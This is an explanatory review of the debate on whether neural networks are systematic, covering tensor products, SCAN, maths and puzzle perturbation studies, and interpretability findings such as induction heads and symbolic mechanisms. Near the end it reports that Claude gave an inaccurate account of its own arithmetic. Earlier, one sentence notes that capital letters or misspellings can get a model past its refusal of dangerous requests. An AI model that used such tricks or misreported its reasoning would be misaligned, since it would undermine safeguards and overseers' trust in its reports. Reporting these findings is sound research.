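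For example, they can appeal to limited memory, which also rules out Block's table of conversations in practice. A list of every sentence relating two of 1,000 names would have a million entries, and a network too small to store it could instead learn the names, the relation and the rule. Biologists often explain regularities in this way. Fast-swimming fish are streamlined because a brick-shaped fish would be too slow to survive, even though no law of anatomy rules out a fish of that shape.

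In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) accept that something like this could work. In their view, a single systematic network wouldn't contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would. Connectionists still have to show that training does this. Griffiths and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained on perfectly systematic data failed to generalize systematically, so such data isn't always enough.

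### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky answered Fodor and Pylyshyn by showing how a network can represent the structure of a sentence without setting aside separate units for each word. If a network gives each word a pattern of numbers and simply adds the patterns, "John saw Mary" and "Mary saw John" have the same total. *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987) solved this by multiplying each word's pattern by a pattern for its role before adding. Mathematicians call the result of this multiplication a tensor product.

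Here are some small patterns to try it with:

| Word | Pattern | Role | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | (1, 2) | Subject | (1, 1, 0) |
| saw | (2, 5) | Verb | (0, 0, 1) |
| Mary | (3, 1) | Object | (1, −1, 0) |

To multiply two patterns, you multiply every number in one by every number in the other. For John as subject, 1 × (1, 1, 0) gives one row of three numbers and 2 × (1, 1, 0) gives another. You do the same for the other two words and add up the results:

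| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| John × subject | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| saw × verb | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 5 |
| Mary × object | 3, −3, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Total for "John saw Mary" | 4, −2, 2 | 3, 1, 5 |

The six numbers in the total are the activities of six units, and together they represent the sentence. To find out who did the seeing, you multiply each row of the total by the subject pattern, position by position, and add:

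row 1: 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 + 2 × 0 = 2

row 2: 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 4

Then you divide by 1² + 1² + 0² = 2 to correct for the size of the subject pattern. The answer is (1, 2), the pattern for John. Mary and the verb contribute nothing to it because the role patterns are orthogonal, meaning that if you multiply any two position by position, the results add up to zero. You can recover Mary in the same way, using the object pattern.

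"Mary saw John" becomes 4, 2, 2 and 3, −1, 5, so the network can distinguish the two sentences. A network that can multiply any of these words by any of these roles can represent both.

The role patterns don't have to be orthogonal. Smolensky showed that you can recover every word exactly as long as no role pattern is a mixture of the others, though the calculation is less direct. Three role units allow only three such patterns. If you add more roles, the recovered words gradually become less accurate.

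None of the six units stands for John. The 4 in the first row, for instance, is 1 from John plus 3 from Mary. The total therefore does not meet van Gelder's standard for a sentence-like representation, even though a simple calculation recovers John from it.

Smolensky (1990) explains in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that he began this work in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He didn't want to use networks merely to run symbolic programs, because he expected the result to be as brittle as other symbolic AI. He thinks symbols often usefully describe the information in a network, but the processing usually consists of many numerical influences acting at once.

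In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that a theory of the mind has to make systematicity a matter of natural law, and that Smolensky's did not. A network can use tensor products, but nothing forces it to. Robert Hadley, a cognitive scientist at Simon Fraser University, noticed that if this objection is sound, it probably defeats every other network model of the time as well. This standard may be too strict, since it would also rule out the biologist's explanation of why fish are streamlined.

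Fodor (1997) still argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution failed. He described its patterns as vectors that encode classical trees, the branching diagrams that show how a sentence breaks into parts. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma behind this objection. If connectionists can't explain systematicity, they don't have an adequate theory of the mind, but if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, Fodor's term for a system of mental symbols, they don't have an alternative to his theory. Whether Smolensky escapes this dilemma depends on whether a pattern from which you can calculate a tree already counts as a tree.

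### How systematic people are

Other critics think that Fodor and Pylyshyn overstated how systematic people are. *Connectionism and the language of thought* mentions connectionists who declined the challenge because they thought the supposed regularities were spurious. Griffiths and colleagues cite evidence that what people know about the world interferes with their logic. For example, if everything made from plants is healthy and cigarettes are made from plants, it follows that cigarettes are healthy. Many people will say it doesn't follow, because they know cigarettes are unhealthy, but they will accept the same reasoning about salads.

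Defenders of the classical view answer that an ability can be systematic even if people don't always use it that way. Goodale and Mascarenhas suggest that someone who once had an unpleasant experience with a man called Bill might react differently to a sentence about Bill, but this wouldn't show a gap in the person's grammar. *Systematicity* also reports direct evidence for the classical view, from psychological data in which people generalized from structure alone. Networks that used tensors matched the degree to which people did this, but two common types of network didn't.

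Researchers can reasonably distinguish what people are able to do from how they perform on a given occasion, but they have to apply the same distinction to networks. Griffiths and colleagues note that memory limits, the usual explanation for why people get lost in long sentences, may also explain some of the networks' failures. No experiment could favour the network if researchers treated every human mistake as a lapse and every network mistake as a missing ability.

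### Marcus's three claims

Marcus (2001), in *The Algebraic Mind*, separated three of the things that "the mind uses symbols" can mean. He argued that minds represent relations between variables, have structured representations, and keep track of individuals separately from kinds. A system could do any of these without the others. For instance, a simple spreadsheet of customers has variables and a separate row for each individual, but it lacks the structure to put one sentence inside another.

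Marcus illustrated the need for variables with the simple rule of copying the input. Suppose you train a simple network to copy four-digit binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, but you use only even numbers, such as 0110 and 1010, which always end in 0. If you then give it 1111, the network will tend to answer 1110, while most people who had seen the same examples would answer 1111.

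The learning rule explains why. The slope for each weight is proportional to the input that comes through it, so when an input is always 0, the slope is 0 and the weight never changes. The correct output for the last digit has also always been 0. What the network learns about copying the first three digits doesn't carry over to the fourth, because different weights control the fourth digit. Someone who understands the task as "for any x, answer x" can apply that to the fourth digit too.

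Structured representations can nest one phrase inside another. In "the dog that chased the cat ran away", a listener has to understand that the dog ran away, even though the words "the cat ran away" appear in the sentence. Smolensky's method can handle this too, because the pattern for a whole phrase can fill a role in the pattern for a larger phrase.

The distinction between individuals and kinds matters when two things look the same. Suppose two identical white cups are on a table and someone pours coffee into one. If a network represents a cup only by its features, whatever it learns about the full cup will also apply to the empty one. The network needs a separate record for each cup, such as its position.

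In the preface to *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus complains that people thought he was arguing against all neural networks, even though he repeatedly told them otherwise. He was objecting to particular kinds of network, and he has since become a prominent supporter of hybrid systems. His claims are compatible with a brain made entirely of neurons, as long as the neurons somehow implement variables, structure and records of individuals.

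### What this means for building machines

Only Newell and Simon made a claim about every possible intelligent system. Fodor and Pylyshyn, and Marcus, were trying to explain existing minds. Even if every human thought is made of symbols, that doesn't mean a machine has to work the same way to do the same job. An engineer who needs the four-sentence language can just store the four sentences in a list. A machine can also be systematic without being capable. The small program that works out who is whose grandparent is perfectly systematic, but it can't do anything else.

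Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument has a practical consequence for testing. If a symbolic program correctly handles "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", an engineer who can read its rules knows that it will also handle any other three names. With a network, the engineer can only try examples. A vocabulary of 1,000 names allows a billion sentences of this form, so a million tests would cover only 0.1% of them. If the network gets about 1,000 of the billion sentences wrong, a million random tests still have about a 37% chance of missing every error. An error rate that low hardly matters for a chatbot, but it would matter for a system that handles bank transfers.

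Marcus's claims are more useful to someone designing a network, because they help predict where a particular design will fail. An engineer who knows about the copying problem can make the network use the same weights for every digit, much as a convolutional network uses one filter across a whole picture. This builds in part of what a variable does. Adding some odd numbers to the training data is even easier, as long as someone has noticed they were missing.

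## Experiments on recombining known parts in new ways

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic. Test scores can't provide one, but experiments can show whether a particular network can handle new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers first used tiny artificial languages, which let them control exactly what a network had seen, and later used school mathematics and puzzles.

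### Walking, running and jumping

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. A network has to translate each command into a series of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| run twice | RUN RUN |
| walk left and run twice | LTURN WALK RUN RUN |

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard choice for translation. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands, about 840, still gave a score of about 93%, so the networks weren't just memorizing. But when the training commands are chosen at random, almost every part of a test command has already appeared in training in some other combination. Lake and Baroni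 therefore held out particular kinds of command in their next experiments.

| Commands held out of training | Best score on those commands |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All those needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the network was trained on "jump" by itself about 10,000 times, and on every combination of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". It still couldn't carry out "jump twice".

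"Turn left" went much better than "jump" because turning left is part of the answer to many other commands, such as "walk left". The training data therefore included that action in many combinations, whereas JUMP appeared only as the answer to "jump". The few mistakes with "turn left" were still strange, as when one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

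The network had little evidence that "jump" was the same kind of word as "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some commands that combined "jump" with other words. With eight of these, the network got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Someone who had worked out a rule for "twice" would hardly need 32 examples to apply it to a new verb. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would have no trouble with the original test, but they didn't try it on anyone.

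*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) found that convolutional networks handled new combinations better than recurrent ones, though their errors still followed no consistent rule.

### A new language in every question

Six years later, the same two researchers concentrated on changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), they trained a standard transformer by a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Each training item contains a small new language, and the network has to work out what the words mean from examples. In the language below, "fep" means "three times", "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after.

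| Example | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

The network receives the question and up to 14 examples as a single input. If the question is "zup fep", the right answer is yellow yellow yellow, although "zup" appears only by itself in the examples. A harder question is "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The first three words give green red green, "lug" gives blue, and "kiki" swaps the order of these two parts, so the answer is blue green red green.

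Lake and Baroni trained a network on 100,000 items, each containing a question in an invented language and examples showing what the words mean. The meanings change between items, so "zup" may mean red in one and something else in the next. The network therefore can't store the meanings in its weights. Gradient descent instead favours weights that let the network work out each word's meaning from the examples and use it to answer the question. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on languages it hadn't seen.

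Lake and Baroni also gave the task to 25 people, who got 80.7% of the answers exactly right. The best network got 100% when it always gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% when it picked answers at random in proportion to the probabilities it assigned them. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving exactly one colour for every word. This similarity is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had deliberately put such mistakes into its training, at about the rate people made them.

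The method also solved the "jump" problem. Lake and Baroni repeatedly swapped the meanings of SCAN's words during training, and the network then got only 0.22% of held-out "jump" commands wrong, compared with 99.27% for a similar network with ordinary training. It still failed on all the commands that needed longer series of actions. Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but they expected the method to work only on new languages that resembled the ones in training.

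### The June 2026 re-test

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers, keeping the same three rules and the same examples. They generated 100 random commands and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the commands right under every assignment, 24 under some assignments but not others, and 25 under none.

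One of the commands it struggled with was, in the words of the language above, "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The correct answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red. The network gave the correct colours in 46% of cases. Another 24% of its answers would be right if you grouped the words differently, and the other 30% were wrong however you grouped them. Yet it could solve "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which differs by one word. (The answer to that one is six yellows, so a network could mix up the order completely without anyone noticing.)

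The network's accuracy also depended on which colour was assigned to the word that had only appeared by itself. On the "dax blicket" command, accuracy was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Lake suggested by email that the fixed order of the examples might be the cause. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the examples, overall accuracy on the command rose to 64%, but accuracy for yellow was still only 41%. Someone who had learned what "blicket" means wouldn't find it harder to apply to yellow things.

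Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed "fep" to mean other numbers of repetitions. Lake and Baroni's training had included rules that produce between two and eight colours. The network learned to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less reliably for the higher numbers. It couldn't learn to repeat a colour nine times or just once. It failed even when the question was identical to one of the examples, so that it only had to copy the answer. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any rules that produce four colours, and it couldn't reliably repeat a colour four times.

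Lake and Baroni had warned that their method wouldn't extend to kinds of rule the network hadn't practised, so the failures with one and nine repetitions are roughly what they predicted. The 25 commands the network never solved are more damaging, because they use the same words and rules as the commands it did solve. But Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't give their new commands to people. They strongly suspect people would do better, and they are probably right, though people got about a fifth of the original questions wrong.

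### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

In 2025 Woydt and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt found that the languages Lake and Baroni had used to test their network were less new than they seemed. If you ignore which made-up word goes with which rule, 179 of the 200 languages used a set of rules that had already occurred in training. The network also did badly on a few of the languages. In the worst case it got 41% of answers right, largely because it treated a word for "twice" as if it meant "three times".

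In their second study, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained their own copy of the network. It got 95.2% on Lake and Baroni's test questions, but they found that most of these were short and easy. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word questions to 64.5% on eight-word questions, even though these lengths were within the training range.

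Willkomm and colleagues then gave the network examples of two rules, one that reverses the order of two things and one that keeps it, and asked questions that applied the reversing rule, then the other rule, then the reversing rule again. The network got every question wrong, and most of its answers were what you would get by reversing every time. But when they split each question in two, asking first for the inner part and then for the last step with the correct inner result filled in, the network got both halves right in 98.8% of cases.

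This network could recombine parts it knew. It scored 95% on rules whose two halves had never occurred together in training, against 96% on familiar rules. But it couldn't use the result of one step in the next. Doubling its width raised its score on the standard questions by only about two percentage points.

But the network had to answer in one go. If it could have written down the inner result before taking the last step, it would have faced the two easier questions that it nearly always got right. Language models can do this, so the failure may be due more to answering without notes than to a general limit of neural networks. Woydt and colleagues similarly argued that such systems need to be able to check and correct the rules they infer.

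### Judging networks by human standards

Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue that neural networks now show about as much compositionality as people do if you judge both by the same tests. Much of their evidence comes from large models. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data, and most of its new sentences were grammatical. Later models could write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, or draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. In one comparison, models were about as good as people at checking whether a picture matched a complicated description.

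The poem and the teddy bear are anecdotes, as Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody can search all the training data for something similar. The GPT-2 figure is better evidence because researchers compared GPT-2's sentences with its training text. Griffiths and colleagues also cite Lake and Baroni's network, but the re-tests have made that part of their case much weaker.

They think a gap in compositionality remains between networks and people, but that it is smaller than ever. For example, capital letters or misspellings can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse.

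Both sides could be right, because they use different standards. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare the network with the rules, while Griffiths and colleagues compare it with people, who break the rules too. The obvious next step is to give people the 100 commands from the re-test and the three-step questions from Darmstadt. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how people would do on their hardest questions.

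### Word problems with new numbers

Language models have seen so much text that researchers can't easily tell which combinations are new to them. One way around this is to alter familiar questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths questions, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The reasoning stayed the same, so a model that understood the original should have been able to solve the other versions.

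GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on grade-school math questions and on altered versions with new names or numbers. Most models did better on the originals than on a typical set of altered questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The size of the drop varied a lot, and it was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer by adding conditions. For example, suppose a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs 6 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24. With a 25% discount on bills over $10, it costs $18. Accuracy fell with each extra condition. More steps give a model more chances to make a mistake, so the drop alone doesn't show that it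 can't reason, but Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps could explain.

One test added a detail to math questions that made no difference to the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this cut one small model's accuracy by over 65%, and stronger models also got noticeably worse. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant detail, generally didn't help.

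Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models couldn't do genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data. The kiwi result is good evidence of imitation, since a model that has mostly seen problems where every number matters will tend to use every number. The researchers expected schoolchildren to be more consistent than the models, but they didn't test any.

The results for changed names and numbers have held up less well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 of the models and took into account that 50 versions of one question aren't 50 independent questions. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect wasn't significant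 in any of the four other prompt formats they tried. They didn't re-examine the results for irrelevant details, so their criticism doesn't apply to those.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a model was less robust on the altered problems when it wrote code than when it reasoned in words. If arithmetic were the main problem, having a program do the sums should have helped. A computer will run a program that contains a mistake, but a model reasoning in words may still correct one along the way.

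### Towers and river crossings

Altering a school problem changes its surface details, while puzzles let researchers vary the number of steps in a problem and keep the rules the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255.

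Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Claude solved the tower with 5 disks almost every time and began to fail at around 8. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

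Part of the collapse needs no special explanation, because any mistake spoils the whole solution. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A person working without pencil and paper would show a similar "collapse". But the lack of pencil and paper can't fully explain the result, because Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, yet went wrong before the 50th with 12.

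Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found a worse problem in a puzzle about moving pairs of people across a river. With six or more pairs and a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues counted the models as failing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-tested the two puzzles, also criticized the use of unsolvable puzzles. This mistake invalidates the results for large groups, but the results for small groups still stand. Claude failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves, and typically went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that Claude had seen few river puzzles of that size in training, which would fit the idea that the models rely heavily on familiar examples.

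Lawsen also argued that models stop early because the full list of moves is long. One model wrote that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the method, but not that they could have worked it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the program must have appeared many times in their training data.

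### Newer models

More capable models avoid many of these failures but still fail on less familiar kinds of question. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based in seven ways, each at several levels of severity. The stronger models mostly handled changes in format and wording.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of change to the text of much harder problems, from the AIME competition. The average loss of accuracy differed enormously between models:

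| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude 4.6 Opus did about as badly as Nemotron-7B, a model with only 7 billion weights, which suggests that size alone doesn't bring robustness. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that such changes can have almost no effect on a network, but something besides size, perhaps the details of training, must determine whether this happens. All five models are from before the autumn of 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also gives examples of leading models losing accuracy on altered olympiad problems, though examples can't show how common such losses are.

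Language models have also improved at combining newly learned rules. GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's made-up languages, according to figures Goodale and Mascarenhas quote from the 2023 study. When it could keep its reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which also require players to combine rules they have just learned. A network that can keep its reasoning can evidently recombine rules extensively, but this doesn't show whether it could do as much in a single step, as the small networks had to.

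Language models still struggle with questions that have no answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* found that performance collapsed when models needed to recognize that they couldn't answer, most sharply when the question rested on an impossible premise. Such a question might ask how many kiwis Oliver has left after giving away more than he picked. The result gives some reason to doubt Lawsen's claim that models lost marks on the river puzzle for correctly recognizing that it was impossible.

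## What has been found inside trained networks

A network that gets every test question right may be following a rule or combining thousands of special cases that happen to cover the test. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which.

Most of these studies examine transformers. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers as its internal state and updates the list layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and units called neurons process the information at each position. Llama-3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, for a total of 5,120 heads.

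### Reading a state and changing it

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, without boards or rules. They then trained a probe, a much smaller network that predicts from the transformer's internal state whether each square is empty, black or white. The probe got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about a quarter on a network with random weights.

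A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but the network might not use it. So Li and colleagues altered the internal state until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that board. This is much better evidence that the network keeps a record of the board and uses it to predict moves.

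Researchers can also run a network on two different inputs and copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, which they call patching. They measure the effect with the scores that the network gives to two possible answers:

effect = (new answer − old answer, after patching) − (new answer − old answer, before patching)

The "new answer" is the one that would be right if the copied part did what the researchers think it does. Suppose the new answer scores 5 before patching and 8 afterwards, while the old answer drops from 9 to 6. The effect is (8 − 6) − (5 − 9) = 6. If the copied part doesn't matter, the effect is close to 0. Finally, researchers can disable a part and see whether the network still does the task.

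These methods can mislead. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain responses, because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes and even some causal tests can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. The Othello result holds up fairly well by this standard, since its probe did far worse on an untrained network.

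### Induction heads

One of the simplest rule-like mechanisms in language models completes a repeated phrase. Researchers at Anthropic described it in 2021 and 2022. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorla Quent, and many pages later the word "Zorla" appears again. Two attention heads cooperate to predict "Quent":

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "Quent" now contains a record that the previous word was "Zorla".
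2. At the second "Zorla", a head in a later layer searches for a position with that record. It finds "Quent" and raises the probability that "Quent" comes next.

The second head, called an induction head, works for names that never occurred in training because it matches words regardless of their meaning. An attention head uses the same weights at every position, so it avoids the failure of Marcus's digit-copying network.

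Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form quite suddenly, early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier parts of a text. In small models, disabling these heads damaged that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the ability appeared together.

### Completing a pattern of variables

An induction head has to find the same word again, so it can't complete a pattern in which all the words change. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that requires this. The model sees two examples made of random pieces of words and has to complete a third:

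- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, ?

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "ks". In other problems the rule is ABB, and the answer here would be "ixe". Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of such problems right. Yang and colleagues found that it did so in three stages:

| Part of the model | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers | Turn words into variables, according to which words match | "iac, ilege, iac" becomes A, B, A |
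| Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers | Continue the pattern of variables | After A, B comes A |
| Retrieval heads, in later layers | Find the word that the variable stands for in the current line | A is "ks" |

To find the first two kinds of head, Yang and colleagues compared prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Iac, ilege, iac" and "ilege, iac, iac" both end in "iac", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they patched the state of certain heads from one prompt into the other, the model shifted towards the answer the other rule would give. Because the word was the same in both prompts, those heads must have been carrying information about its role. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the words in the last line.

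A decoder trained to identify a problem's rule from the heads' output was right more than 98% of the time on problems with completely different words.

As Yang and colleagues switched off the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead chose heads at random, or chose the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of the model's heads to do as much damage.

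They tested 13 models from four families. The Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect when given ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models, which are older and mostly much smaller, did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. This fits the idea that the mechanism produces the ability, although the newer models differ from GPT-2 in many other ways.

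The same three stages appeared when models continued letter patterns and when they completed verbal analogies with synonyms and antonyms. But the heads that mattered for verbal analogies often differed from those that mattered for the other tasks. The models therefore seem to have several mechanisms with a similar structure, rather than one general-purpose symbol processor.

The last stage works only if the model keeps track of which word belongs to which variable. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) found one way that models do this. If a text states that Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, the model adds one pattern of numbers to its states for "Ann" and "Paris" and a different one to those for "Bob" and "Rome". When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the patterns, the models mixed up who lived where. The patterns work as tags and serve much the same purpose as the role patterns in Smolensky's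 tensor products, except that the model adds them instead of multiplying. They also let a model keep facts about separate individuals apart, which is part of what Marcus thought a mind must do.

### What makes the variables appear

Yang and colleagues studied models that other people had trained, so they couldn't tell why the mechanism had formed. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a similar task. Their test was to change the role of the third word in the example without changing the word:

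new state = old state − average state for an A + average state for a B

If the network uses A and B as variables, this should make it give the answer for ABB when the example follows ABA. The share of problems in which this happens, which Li and Webb call the flip rate, depended heavily on how varied the training data were.

| What they varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
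|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of different words | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

With only 200 examples, the networks failed to generalize. But the networks in the last row did very well on ordinary test questions, whether or not they had variables inside. If a word was always an A in training, a network could just learn that fact about the word. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so words that had always been A now appeared as B. With 100 words and two rules, networks that had learned from fixed roles failed this test, but networks with a larger vocabulary passed it.

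This helps explain how researchers can disagree so much about networks that get the same scores. It also gives connectionists part of what Woydt and colleagues asked of them, a training method that reliably produces systematic networks. However, the task is tiny, and a language with two roles is much simpler than English.

In Li and Webb's experiments, symbolic mechanisms didn't seem to depend on the design of the network. They removed three features of the transformer that might help with symbols, one at a time, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or above. Multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, developed the same signs of variables. The design does seem to matter on other tasks. Grant (2025) reports in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* that recurrent networks can develop variables that stand for numbers, while transformers with few layers learn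 very different solutions.

### Adding by rotating

The best-understood network that adds does not use the symbolic rules for digits that people are taught. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned to add numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles.

A clock face works the same way with 12 in place of 113. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 7 is 210°. A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and it can add two angles with these identities:

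cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y

For 8 + 7, the cosines are −0.5 and −0.87 and the sines are −0.87 and −0.5. Therefore

cosine of the sum = (−0.5 × −0.87) − (−0.87 × −0.5) = 0

sine of the sum = (−0.87 × −0.87) + (−0.5 × −0.5) ≈ 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock, the correct time seven hours after 8 o'clock. The calculation involved no digits or carrying.

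With 113 numbers on one dial, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart and easy to confuse, so the network used five dials that turn at different speeds. For each possible answer, it took the difference between the answer's angle and the sum's angle on each dial, then added up the cosines of those differences. Only the right answer gets a cosine of 1 on every dial. The network's predictions got much worse when Nanda and colleagues removed the speeds it relied on, but not when they removed the others.

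At first, the network memorized the sums in its training data and failed on the rest. It began to get new sums right only much later in training. Some of Li and Webb's networks changed in a similar way. When they had few words to learn from, they first solved the task without variables, and developed variables long after they were already getting the answers right.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that three language models also use angles to represent numbers, which lie on a kind of spiral. A number's position along the spiral gives its rough size, and one of the angles repeats every ten numbers, so it gives the last digit.

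### How Claude added 36 and 59

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, and had learned to do the calculation separately, through practice at predicting text. A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore poor evidence about whether it used symbols.

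The path for last digits also became active when the model had to work out the year in a journal citation from the volume number, although the text did not present this as a sum. But the method used to find this path often fails. Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Many narrow rules

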